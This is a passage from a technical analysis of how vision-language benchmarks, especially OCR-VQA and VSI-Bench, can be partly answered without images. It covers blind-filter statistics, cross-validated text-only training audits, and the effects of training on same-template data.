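Twenty-seven random guessers would give 6.75 correct answers per question on average, so a threshold of six would remove about half the questions by chance alone. MMStar's preliminary check is much stronger evidence because eight random guessers would almost never produce six correct answers. More than half of ScienceQA passes this check, so most of those questions must be answerable from text or familiar to the models from training.

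The filter used by Asadi and colleagues removes many more questions as more models are compared. Each of their three models answered between 772 and 858 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the images, which is less than half. Removing every question that any of the models got right left only 428. Asadi and colleagues accept that the remaining questions are suitable only for comparing those three models.

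Real models do not guess independently, because they learn from similar text and tend to prefer the same answers. When one correct model is enough to remove a question, lucky guesses will therefore usually remove fewer questions than the table suggests. When the rule requires many correct models, shared preferences can cause more questions to be removed. If 20 models all favour option C, for example, every question whose answer happens to be C will look solvable without the image.

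### What DatBench's filter did to OCR-VQA

OCR-VQA supplied 100,424 of DatBench's 118,580 document questions. The team reports blind removals only for document questions as a whole, but the totals limit what can have happened to OCR-VQA:

- If the filter removed all 18,156 questions from the other document datasets, it removed 29,742 from OCR-VQA, or 29.6%.
- If it removed none of the others, all 47,898 removals came from OCR-VQA, or 47.7%.

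Yes/no questions make up about 39% of OCR-VQA in the public previews, which is in the middle of this range. At that share, the sample contains about 39,200 of them. If the filter removed all of these and nothing else from OCR-VQA, the remaining removals, about 8,700, would be 48% of the other document questions. That is plausible because the charts also lost 48% at the same threshold.

Luck alone could have removed nearly all the yes/no questions. The DatologyAI team chose a threshold of one for datasets with open-ended answers because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact string. That holds for a book title, but a model guessing between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. The chance that 27 independent guessers all get a yes/no question wrong is (1/2)^27, or about one in 134 million. The compute records suggest that one of the models never ran on the documents, but even with 26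 guessers the chance is only about one in 67 million.

The exact threshold also makes little difference. The main text says that one model's correct answer was enough to remove a question, while the appendix implies that it took more than one. If it took two and the models guessed independently, about one yes/no question in five million would remain.

A model can answer a question correctly without the image even when the text doesn't determine the answer. Suppose OCR-VQA asks "Is this book related to Travel?" about a guide to Rome and about a law textbook. Without the covers, the two inputs are identical, so a model has no basis for answering "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. But if one model always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No", each question gets a correct answer from one of them, so the filter removes both questions.

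OCR-VQA has only about 69 different questions, so such pairs occur throughout it, and no blind model can be expected to do better than the best fixed answer to each wording. Based on the previews, those answers would be correct for an estimated 22% to 27% of the whole dataset, depending on how unevenly the genres are distributed. DatBench's filter removed at least 29.6%, which is more than any single blind model could answer unless those estimates are too low.

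The models can't all have given the same answers either. If they had, the filter would have removed only about half of the yes/no questions, which is 20% of OCR-VQA. The rest of the removals must have come from models that disagreed or from other types of question. Genre questions are the most likely of these other types, because a model may correctly guess a genre such as "Travel" but will hardly ever guess a title.

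The threshold for yes/no questions would have to be much higher. With a threshold of at least 19 correct models out of 27, the filter would remove 2.6% of yes/no questions if the models guessed independently. An auditor would still have to check the balance of the remaining answers, because if models tend to answer "No" without an image, the filter would remove questions whose correct answer is "No" and keep those whose correct answer is "Yes".

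OCR-VQA's yes/no questions still aren't good tests of vision, but DatBench's 40% figure doesn't measure the share of document questions a model can answer without the document.

### One correct answer in ten attempts

The same problem arises when a single model attempts each question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B each of the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K, a training set of video and image questions, ten times without the visual input. They counted a question as answerable if at least one of the ten answers was correct. They did not use this rule for the benchmark scores above.

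| Questions | Right at least once in ten | Right all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.5% | 7.1% |
| Image | 33.4% | 1.0% |
| All | 51.6% | 3.7% |

A random guesser would get a four-option question right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time, and a yes/no question 99.9% of the time. The 74.5% for video questions is therefore not by itself evidence of a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues suggest that video questions are easier to answer without the video because language models wrote many of them. The difference between video and image questions may be real, but it could also arise if more of the video questions were multiple-choice.

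Requiring ten correct answers is also an imperfect test, because a model that always chooses the same option will be right all ten times whenever that option is correct. A better check is to reorder the options and see whether the model still chooses the same content. Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found 97% agreement, so a preference for a particular letter is unlikely to explain its answers. The model could still consistently prefer a plausible but unsupported answer.

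The paper's main filter kept the 69.1% of questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong when asked once. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B also failed on 85% of these. But Qwen failed on 75.5% of the whole set, so it would have failed on about the same share of any random selection. The 85% figure is only about 10 percentage points higher than chance would predict.

The filter may still be useful for choosing training data. After training on the questions it kept, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 59.5% on the three video benchmarks with 64 frames, up from 57.2%. Video-R1, an existing version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the full set, averaged only 53.3%. However, Video-R1 also had an earlier stage of supervised training, so the questions may not account for the whole difference.

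### What a blind score cannot separate

A correct blind answer may come from knowledge of the world, a lucky guess or an artifact of the template, and all three raise the score equally. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a question about what a person climbing down a cliff relies on for support. "A rope" is a sensible answer without the video. The wording of another question, about how a cookie changes after being decorated, points to "It becomes more colorful". A model asked what a cat is doing may correctly guess that it is grooming itself.

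GPT-OSS-120B has no training on images or video, yet it scored 45.0% on Video-MME, almost the same as the 45.2% that GPT-5-mini scored without the videos. A model therefore doesn't need training on video to reach a blind score of this size. The comparison can't separate the effect of general knowledge from that of memorized test questions, because a language model's training data may include the benchmark's text from the web.

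Even a model's explanation of its answer does little to show whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues found that models often described details of images they had never received, in the same confident style they use for real ones. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that models answer without an image in two different ways, either directly from the text or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there.

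Ben-Levi and colleagues selected questions for which small changes in wording affected whether a model gave nearly the same response with and without the image. They then used a simple classifier to identify these responses from the model's internal activity while it had the image. The classifier was right 72% of the time for a small model and 61% for a larger one, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the activity carries some information about the behaviour, but it does not establish that there are two processes, a question they leave to future work. Giving the same answer twice also does not prove that a model ignored the image, because a model that guesses correctly without the image should give the same answer after looking at it.

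A low blind score does not rule out artifacts either. A general-purpose model that has never trained on OCR-VQA is unlikely to have learned which genres usually go with "Yes" in that dataset. It could score close to 50% on the yes/no questions without the cover images, while a model that had learned those associations would score well above that.

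## Training a text-only model on the test questions

A model needs many question-answer pairs from a templated dataset to learn its patterns, but an ordinary blind test provides a few at most. Brown and colleagues therefore train a language model on the text of some test questions and check whether it gets better at answering the rest. Their paper appeared in November 2025, and they reported smaller effects in an October 2026 revision.

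### Habits that one question doesn't reveal

More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Someone asked how many chairs are in an unseen room might well guess four or six from that question alone, but "2" is the obvious guess for anyone who has seen a few dozen of the benchmark's counting questions with their answers.

CV-Bench is a templated multiple-choice benchmark on counting, the relative position of objects, depth and distance. Its depth questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, so always choosing the books would be correct on 94% of them. This pattern would be hard to predict from general knowledge, since a book can be on a nearby table or a distant shelf.

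A model that has not been trained on a benchmark can easily miss such patterns. *CausalSpatial* (2026) introduces a benchmark on how objects in a scene affect one another and reports a check for shortcuts in its templates and answer options. In one condition, models received only the answer options, and in another, a general description of the question category replaced the question. The models chose "Not Sure" between 65% and 97% of the time and scored well below random guessing. The paper takes this as ruling out a systematic bias in the answers. But a model that chooses "Not Sure" has not guessed, and the check did not include training on the benchmark's questions, so the answers may still follow a pattern that a model could learn.

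### How the Test-set Stress-Test works

Brown and colleagues call their procedure the Test-set Stress-Test. It uses cross-validation, a standard way of testing a model on data it has not trained on:

1. The auditor discards the images and keeps the text of each question, its answer options and its reference answer.
2. The auditor divides the questions into five parts, called folds.
3. A copy of Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot process images, trains on four of the folds.
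4. The trained copy answers the questions in the fifth fold.
5. The auditor repeats steps 3 and 4 with a fresh copy for each fold, until every question has an answer from a copy that did not train on it.

To save time, the training uses LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The first version of the paper gives a running time of about 20 minutes per benchmark on four A100 GPUs.

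The benchmark's score is the average credit for the held-out answers:

H = (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ), summed over all N questions

gain = H − Z

Here c(xᵢ) is the credit for the answer to question xᵢ under the benchmark's scoring rule, and Z is the score of the same language model before training, also without images. Each question also gets a score, s(x), which is higher when the held-out copy did well on it from the text alone.

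An invented example with ten counting questions shows the arithmetic. A simple rule stands in for the language model. For each held-out question, it gives the most common answer to training questions about the same object. If there are no such questions, it gives the most common answer overall. The last column, a simple version of s(x), is the share of training questions about the same object whose answer matches the held-out question's correct answer.

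| Fold | Object to count | Reference answer | Rule's answer | Question's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chairs | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Tables | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Chairs | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Tables | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Chairs | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Tables | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Chairs | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Tables | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Chairs | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Lamps | 5 | 2 | 0 |

For the first question, for example, the other four folds contain four questions about chairs, with the answers 2, 4, 2 and 2. The rule therefore predicts "2", and the question scores 3/4.

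The rule gets seven of the ten questions right, or 70%. An untrained model that answers as if every room had four chairs, one table and two lamps would get four right, so the gain is 30 percentage points. A lookup table made from all ten questions would score 80%, because it would contain the answer to the only question about lamps. Holding out each fold prevents this inflated score.

The question about the room with four chairs scores 0 because the pattern leads to the wrong answer. Yet the untrained model in this example answers it correctly without the image, because four is its usual guess. A low score therefore does not prove that a question requires the image.

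### The random forest version

Because it is hard to see what a tuned language model has learned, Brown and colleagues also use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The auditor first describes each question with features such as the object it names and the average answer for that object in the training folds. For questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, the features include how often each kind of object came first, second and so on in the correct answers.

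A random forest trains in seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor and shows which features matter. The features are easy to extract from templated questions, where the contents of each slot are known. They are much harder to design for MMMU, whose exam-style questions have no common form.

VSI-Bench's size questions ask for the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. The random forest scored 61.4% on these under mean relative accuracy, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. One of its six features, the average logarithm of the sizes in the object's category, accounted for 96.8% of the total feature importance, so the forest was mostly giving the typical size for each kind of object.

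This works well for some objects and badly for others. The sizes in the table come from Brown and colleagues. The last column gives the credit for answering with the average size when the true size is one standard deviation larger.

| Object | Average size | Standard deviation | Credit for answering with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm | 1.0 |
| Bed | 216.1 cm | 17.2 cm | 0.9 |
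| Kettle | 23.8 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.9 |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm | 0.2 |
| Radiator | 146.3 cm | 110.4 cm | 0.2 |

Dishwashers come in standard sizes that a language model may already know, so a question about a dishwasher's size hardly tests whether the model can measure anything. This problem is not specific to VSI-Bench. The random forest starts without that knowledge and has to learn every typical size from the training folds.

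Hand-made features can accidentally reveal the answer. Suppose a depth question compares a book with a lamp, and the book was closer in nine out of ten training questions about that pair. One possible feature is how often the question's correct answer was also correct in those training questions. It equals 0.9 if the correct answer is the book and 0.1 if it is the lamp. The random forest could therefore predict the answer from this feature, even when the lamp is closer.

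Brown and colleagues guard against this by requiring that a held-out question's features stay the same if its reference answer changes. How often *book* was the correct answer in training meets this requirement, because calculating it does not require the held-out answer. Some features on their list for CV-Bench break the rule, and they exclude those from all the scores they report.

### Results on five benchmarks

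The current version of the paper reports these gains for Qwen2-7B:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Gain over the untrained blind score |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Mostly templates | 17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Templates | 13.1 points |
| MMStar | Selected from six other benchmarks | 5.4 points |
| Video-MME | No fixed templates | 4.1 points |
| MMMU | No fixed templates | −0.7 points |

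The two templated benchmarks, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, have by far the largest gains. When a program generates questions by filling the same few sentences with values from the same source, a model has many chances to learn which answers go with which values. Five benchmarks are too few to show that templates always have this effect, and these two also share a subject, spatial reasoning.

MMStar's gain is surprising because the benchmark excludes questions that several language models answered correctly without the image. This filtering may have left a pattern of its own, since the plausible-looking option is less often correct among the remaining questions. A model that prefers that option and was not trained on the test questions would score below chance, and part of the gain from training could come from learning to avoid it.

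Training did not help Qwen2-7B on MMMU. Its accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or only about six of the 900 questions. But GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images or this training, about twice what random choice would get. Brown and colleagues conclude that correct answers without images on MMMU come from what models learned in their general training, while many of those available on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from patterns in the test set.

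This difference affects how designers can repair a benchmark. If "2" is the answer too often, they can choose different rooms or objects, but rebalancing the answers to exam questions about the heart will not help if a model already knows the anatomy. The two tests can also give opposite impressions of the same benchmark. An auditor who ran only the untrained test would worry about MMMU, while one who looked only at the gains from training would worry about VSI-Bench.

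The evidence for the contrast has some gaps. GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B are different models, and GPT-4o may have seen some of MMMU's questions on the web, in which case it could answer them from memory rather than from knowledge of the subject. MMMU is also small and covers many academic subjects, so the roughly 720 questions used to train each copy of Qwen2-7B may be too few for it to learn a pattern that occurs in only one subject.

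### Training on separate questions from the same generator

An auditor can also train the text-only model on a separate set of questions from the same generator, which many templated datasets provide, and test it on the whole benchmark. The training set can be much larger than four fifths of the test set. The result also shows what a developer could gain by training on the public data.

*4DP-QA* (Cho, Badki and colleagues, 2026) used one program to generate 400,000 training questions and about 2,200 test questions about how cameras and objects move in videos. The blind tests replaced every frame with a black image. The table compares the results with scores from the real videos.

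| Model | Trained on 4DP-QA | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | 40.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | Black frames | 40.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | Video | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | Video | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | Video | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, on black frames | Black frames | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, on video | Video | 85.1% |
| NVILA-Lite-8B | No | Video | 42.3% |
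| NVILA-Lite-8B | Yes, on black frames | Black frames | 55.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned enough from the text to score about 12 points above random choice, although the untrained blind test had given no sign that the text contained anything useful. Cho and colleagues did not report a blind score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training, so the difference between its score and Gemini-2.5-Pro's does not exactly measure the effect of training. Still, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher after training on black frames than it had with the real videos before training. NVILA-Lite-8B, trained the same way, scored higher than GPT-4o did with the videos.

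Gemini-2.5-Pro also scored far from chance on some question types, although its overall score of 40.0% was close to chance. It scored 44.7% on object motion, where Cho and colleagues put random choice at 28.5%, and 40.1% on spatial questions, where random choice scores 50.0%. The black frames may have influenced its answers, since "stationary" reasonably describes a video in which nothing is visible.

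Cho and colleagues think the bias probably comes from tendencies in the data sources, but their method suggests another possible source. In 10% of the multiple-choice questions, they named an object that was not in the video, and the correct answer was that no such object existed. They also added this option as a wrong answer to 10% of the other questions. Out of 100 questions, the option would then be correct in ten and wrong in nine, so choosing it whenever it appears would be right 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among four options. A model could learn this rule from the training questions without seeing the videos. If the test questions follow the same rule, it would account for part of the gain.

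The benefit from text-only training can be even larger. ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of its public training questions without the images. On the held-out test questions, the model outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. The radiologists presumably had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so their lower score is weak evidence of how well they read X-rays.

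Questions written by people can have learnable patterns too. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, studied SQA3D and ScanQA, two sets of human-written questions about 3D scans of rooms. They compared models trained with the 3D data and without it:

| Model and benchmark | With 3D data | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| LEO on SQA3D | 52.2% | 50.6% |
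| LEO on ScanQA | 32.3% | 33.0% |
| Chat-Scene on SQA3D | 57.2% | 51.4% |

LEO got nearly all of its SQA3D score from the text alone, even though SQA3D's creators had balanced the answers. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about a black rectangular object on a wall, to which the answer is almost always "TV". The small differences also reflect how little these models got from the 3D data. GPT4Scene, a later model, scored 63.3% on SQA3D, so the scans contain useful information that LEO did not use.

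For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues also tried training on separate questions. This raised a video model's blind score by 18.8 points, close to the 17.9 points from cross-validation. The two methods may agree less well on other benchmarks, because human checking or filtering may give the test set regularities that the training set lacks, and only cross-validation on the test questions would find those. Cross-validation also works for benchmarks that have no training set. Its main disadvantage is that it uses little training data, so it may miss patterns that a model could learn from hundreds of thousands of questions.

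### Questions that share a scene

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions on only 288 videos, or about 18 per video. If questions about the same video are split across folds, a model can learn facts about a particular room instead of patterns in how the questions were generated. Suppose only one room in the benchmark has a piano. A training question gives the distance from the piano to the sofa as 1 metre, and a held-out question asks which of four objects is closest to the piano. The sofa is a good guess if it is one of the options.

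A model taking the benchmark normally would not have the answers to other questions about the same room. The auditor can prevent this by using grouped folds, which keep all the questions about one scene together. The same precaution applies when several questions share a book, photograph or document.

### How much the result depends on the model

The first version of Brown and colleagues' paper used Qwen2.5-7B and reported much larger gains of 33.3 points on CV-Bench, 31.4 on VSI-Bench, 8.6 on MMMU and 6.4 on Video-MME. In the current version, the gain is larger on VSI-Bench than on CV-Bench, and there is no gain on MMMU. The templated benchmarks show the largest gains in both versions, but the size of the gains depends on the model and how the auditor runs the test.

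A gain over an untrained model can look impressive just because that model did badly, so it is useful to report the held-out score next to a guessing baseline. In the first version, the untrained model scored 25.0% on VSI-Bench, while always giving the most frequent answer for each task scored 34.0%. The model's first nine points of improvement therefore only brought it level with that baseline, and some of those points may come from learning to answer in the right format.

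The scores for individual questions are less stable than the overall result. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B on VSI-Bench, the two models' rankings of the questions had a correlation of 0.58. About 60% of the 1,000 questions that one model ranked highest were also in the other's top 1,000, compared with about 21% for a random selection. Changing the size and depth of the random forest made little difference to the random forest's ranking.

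The language model and the forest differed much more. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 questions they would remove based on the language model's scores with the 1,000 they would remove based on the forest's. Only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The forest's list contained 31.2% of all object-size questions, while the language model's contained 0.4%.

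Part of the explanation may be that the language model's list ranked questions by how much training raised the model's score on them, whereas the forest's list used the score itself. If Qwen2-7B could already give the length of a typical bed, training would have raised its score on that question very little. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct set of questions to remove, which also affects Iterative Bias Pruning, their method of using these scores to repair a benchmark.

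### What high and low scores leave open

A high text-only score shows that a model could earn points without the image, but other models may still use the image. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this argument for natural language inference, where the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. In experiments that edited the context, models with the full input mostly succeeded on a set of examples that models without the context got wrong, so they could often use the context to overcome the artifact. A model tested on CV-Bench may likewise judge depth correctly even though choosing the books would have given the same answer.

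A low score is even weaker evidence. Qwen2-7B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might learn patterns that it didn't. Too little training data or poor training settings could also keep a model from learning them.

Even a perfect text-only model would miss artifacts that involve the image. Suppose a benchmark asks "Is the chair to the left of the table?" about photographs from two sources, half from each. The answer is "yes" for every photograph from one source and "no" for every one from the other. A text-only model can't do better than 50%. A model given the images could score 100% by recognizing the source from a watermark, without finding the chair or the table.

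In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with patterns of this kind, which no model could detect from only part of the input. They also found some in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. When they added trivial patterns from the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only model, it solved 15% of the examples that earlier researchers had considered hard. An auditor could look for such patterns in a visual benchmark by adding simple image properties, such as size, average colour or source, to the features of the random forest.

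### What the test would probably show for OCR-VQA

Brown and colleagues did not test OCR-VQA, and there appears to be no published result of this kind for it. OCR-VQA has only about 69 different questions, so a text-only model that receives them separately would likely match, but can't beat, the score from always giving the most common answer to each.

On the yes/no questions, the model would learn which genres usually go with "Yes". Its accuracy would probably be about 53% if only Travel is unusually common, and about 63% if half of the genres contain three quarters of the books. On the genre questions, it would learn to name the most common genre, which is right about one time in ten. It would learn almost nothing useful about titles and authors. Year and edition questions seem too rare to affect overall accuracy, which would be about 23% to 27%.

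An untrained blind model would probably get about half of the yes/no questions right and very few of the others, for a total of around 20%. Training might therefore raise the total by only 3 to 7 points, much less than on VSI-Bench. This small gain could still hide flaws in the yes/no questions, because training would hardly help on the title and author questions, which would dilute the overall gain. Reporting results for each question type would avoid this dilution.

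This test doesn't require a language model. The auditor could count the answers to each of the 69 sentences in four folds, then use the most common answer to each as the prediction for the fifth. OCR-VQA's test split has about 100,000 questions, so each sentence appears roughly 1,450 times on average, which is enough for a reliable estimate. All the questions about one book should stay in the same fold.

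The prediction changes if the model sees all the questions about a book together in one prompt. The model could then learn the fixed order of "Yes" and "No" answers. It could also usually answer "What type of book is this?" by taking the genre from the first yes/no question, which names or paraphrases the recorded genre for 150 of the 164 books.

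## Training on the same templates and testing on other wordings

Developers normally train vision-language models with the images, and some of the training questions may come from the same generator as the test questions. This can raise a score even if no test question appears in the training data. A model tuned on OCR-VQA's training split gets practice at reading book covers, but it also learns that genres have names like "Cookbooks, Food & Wine", that "pharmaceutical" refers to "Medical Books", and that questions about some genres are usually answered "Yes". All of this helps on the test split, but only the reading practice would help with a poster or a shop sign.

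### Format, wording, answer frequencies and skill

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a similar effect in 56 language models. They found that practice on a test's task, which they don't regard as cheating, distorts comparisons between models. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. After the researchers tuned every model on the same practice questions, no significant difference remained.

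Newer models showed no advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in MMLU's style. Practice with that format would explain this change, but memorizing the test questions would not.

Answer format also affects scores in visual question answering. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) compares scores on VQA v2, where most answers are one or two words. GPT-4V scored 77.2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 77.8, although the prompt asked for short answers. Two much smaller models that had trained on some VQA v2 questions scored higher, with moondream2 at 79.4 and MM1-3B-Chat at 82.0. Laurençon and colleagues attribute the difference to answer style, though the training could also have taught the small models which answers are common. Style matters more under exact-match scoring.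 *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) gives the example of "12%", which counts as wrong if the reference is "12 percent".

An auditor needs a different test for each thing the model may have learned:

| What training may have taught | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Use a scoring method that accepts equivalent answers |
| Question wording | Reword the questions and keep the answers |
| Answer frequencies | Test the tuned model without the images |
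| Visual skill | Test on images and questions from another source, with different answer frequencies |

These tests can't replace one another. For example, a model that relies on the genre tilt will pass the rewording test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) objects that the result can depend heavily on which training data is used, and that suitable data may not exist. OCR-VQA has a matching training split, so the comparison would be fairly easy to run. Tuning on that split would make the ranking fairer by giving every model the same practice, but it would also teach every model the genre tilt, so the scores would still overstate how well the models use the book covers.

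### A 20-point gain with video and a 19-point gain without it

Brown and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on training a model with questions from the same generator as the test questions. They applied VSI-Bench's procedure to the training portions of the three collections of room scans behind the benchmark, which produced questions of seven of its types, all but route planning. They sampled 10,000 of these questions, with at most 20 of each type per scene, and tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. The table gives the model's scores on the original VSI-Bench.

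| | With video | Without video | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
| After tuning | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Gain | 20.4 points | 18.8 points | 1.6 points |

After tuning, the model scored 8 points higher without the videos than it had with them before tuning. Its score with video rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, but a gain nearly as large was possible without any video, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model got better at judging space.

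The results don't show that 18.8 of the 20.4 points came from shortcuts. If the tuned model correctly gives the length of a bed without the video, it must be using the typical length. With the video, it might do the same, or it might have learned to measure the bed. Both methods earn the point, so two models with very different abilities could produce the same table.

The tuned model scores 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without it, so the credit it earns with the video beyond what it earns on the same questions without it must come to at least 12.4 points. It could be as high as 55.3 points if the model got credit with the video mostly on questions it failed without it. Results for individual questions would narrow this range, but they would not show how the model answered the questions it got right both with and without the video.

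A better check is to show the tuned model a video of the wrong room. Its answer should change if it measures the bed in the video and stay the same if it gives the typical length. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) used this check on systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. One of them, SlideChat, lost no measurable accuracy when it received the wrong slide or no slide.

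Training does not always produce nearly equal gains with and without video. On 4DP-QA, a templated set of questions about camera and object motion, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.6 points higher when trained and tested on the real videos than when trained and tested on black frames. On a debiased version of VSI-Bench, tuning LLaVA-Video-7B also helped clearly more with video than without.

### OCR-VQA as training data

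OCR-VQA is now probably more common as training data than as a test. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used it to train LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied vision-language model. About 80,000 of the 665,000 conversations (12%) they used for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, come from OCR-VQA. At 4.83 questions per book cover, that is roughly 390,000 questions. The twelve benchmarks they tested the model on do not include OCR-VQA.

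Liu and colleagues merged all the questions about an image into one conversation. If they kept the original order, the model could have learned to answer most of the yes/no questions from their position, without using the image.

Each OCR-VQA question also ended with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Adding this sentence to the VQA v2 questions used to train an earlier version of the model raised the model's score on MME, a set of yes/no questions, from 1197.0 to 1323.8. The GQA score barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.8%. Adding OCR-VQA and three other datasets together raised the GQA score from 47.3% to 50.0%, so the effect of OCR-VQA alone is unknown.

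Other developers have reused the mixture or built similar ones:

- *MM1* (2024) lists OCR-VQA among its training data and mostly follows LLaVA's selection.
- Laurençon and colleagues trained Idefics3 on a collection with 801,579 OCR-VQA questions about 165,746 covers, which is almost the whole training split. They gave it little weight, and it supplied only 0.60% of the answer text in the final mixture.
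- The data for LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, extends the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, according to *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025).
- *ETC* (2026) uses the LLaVA-1.5 mixture to tune Qwen3-VL-2B, a much newer model.

Idefics3's training data also combines the questions about each image into a conversation. A model can therefore be trained heavily on OCR-VQA's templates even if its developers never name the dataset.

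### OCR-VQA scores with and without training on it

The early OCR-VQA scores all come from systems trained on the benchmark's own training split. Mishra and colleagues' best system scored 48.3% in 2019. In *LaTr*, Biten, Litman and colleagues list 63.9% for a later system, M4C, and 67.9% for their own, with the same text reader used for both.

Scores for models without such training are harder to find. The most useful comparison is in *CoIN* (2024), a benchmark of how much a model forgets as it is tuned on one dataset after another. *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) explains that one of CoIN's two measures requires the right answer in the requested format, while the other is meant to assess the knowledge behind the answer. On the knowledge measure, for which a language model judges the answers, LLaVA scored 66 on OCR-VQA before tuning and 79 after tuning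 on all of CoIN's datasets together. Before tuning, Qwen-VL scored 74 and MiniGPT-v2 61.

Format alone probably doesn't explain the 13-point difference, because the judge can accept an answer in different words. The difference could come from better reading, or from learning the genre tilt or the dataset's odd categories. CoIN gives no blind scores, which would help separate these explanations.

The label "zero-shot" for the scores before tuning may also be misleading. *ModalPrompt* (2024) reports zero-shot LLaVA scores of 53.58% on OCR-VQA and 61.28% on GQA for the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues' model scored 51.4% on GQA before they added GQA to its training data and 62.0% afterwards. The "zero-shot" model was therefore very likely the finished LLaVA-1.5, which had already been trained on 80,000 OCR-VQA conversations. If CoIN started from the same model, its 13 points measure the effect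 of additional OCR-VQA training and understate the full effect.

| Model | Trained on OCR-VQA | Scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of Mishra and colleagues | Yes | Reference answer | 48.3% |
| M4C | Yes | Reference answer | 63.9% |
| LaTr | Yes | Reference answer | 67.9% |
| LLaVA, before tuning, in *ModalPrompt* | Very likely | Reference answer | 53.6% |
| LLaVA, before tuning, in *CoIN* | Unclear | Language model as judge | 66% |
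| LLaVA, after tuning, in *CoIN* | Yes | Language model as judge | 79% |

The judged scores are not comparable with the others. Under exact match, a model that has never seen OCR-VQA's genre names will usually fail the genre question, since "cookbook" does not match "Cookbooks, Food & Wine". Genre questions make up about 21% of the public previews, so a model could read every cover perfectly and still lose many points.

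Developers of leading models no longer seem to report OCR-VQA scores, and none of the top models of 2026 appear to have a published score. Developers use other tests of reading instead. For example, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) reports 82.9 on OCRBench. OCR-VQA is still used in DatBench and in research on forgetting, where *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses CoIN, which includes OCR-VQA. OCR-VQA comes last in the usual CoIN order, which *Large Continual Instruction Assistant* (2024) also follows, so the final OCR-VQA score in such studies is measured right after training on the same templates, when the model has had no chance to forget them.

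### From template questions to questions people wrote

Models can answer template questions almost perfectly and still do badly on questions people write about the same kind of image. In *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) compared results on CLEVR, the templated dataset of simple solids, with results on CLEVR-Human. For CLEVR-Human, people wrote questions about CLEVR images in any form they liked, but the answers had to come from CLEVR's list, so unfamiliar answers can't explain the lower scores.

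| Model | CLEVR template questions | Human questions | Human questions, after tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 97.7% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 59.9% | 81.7% |

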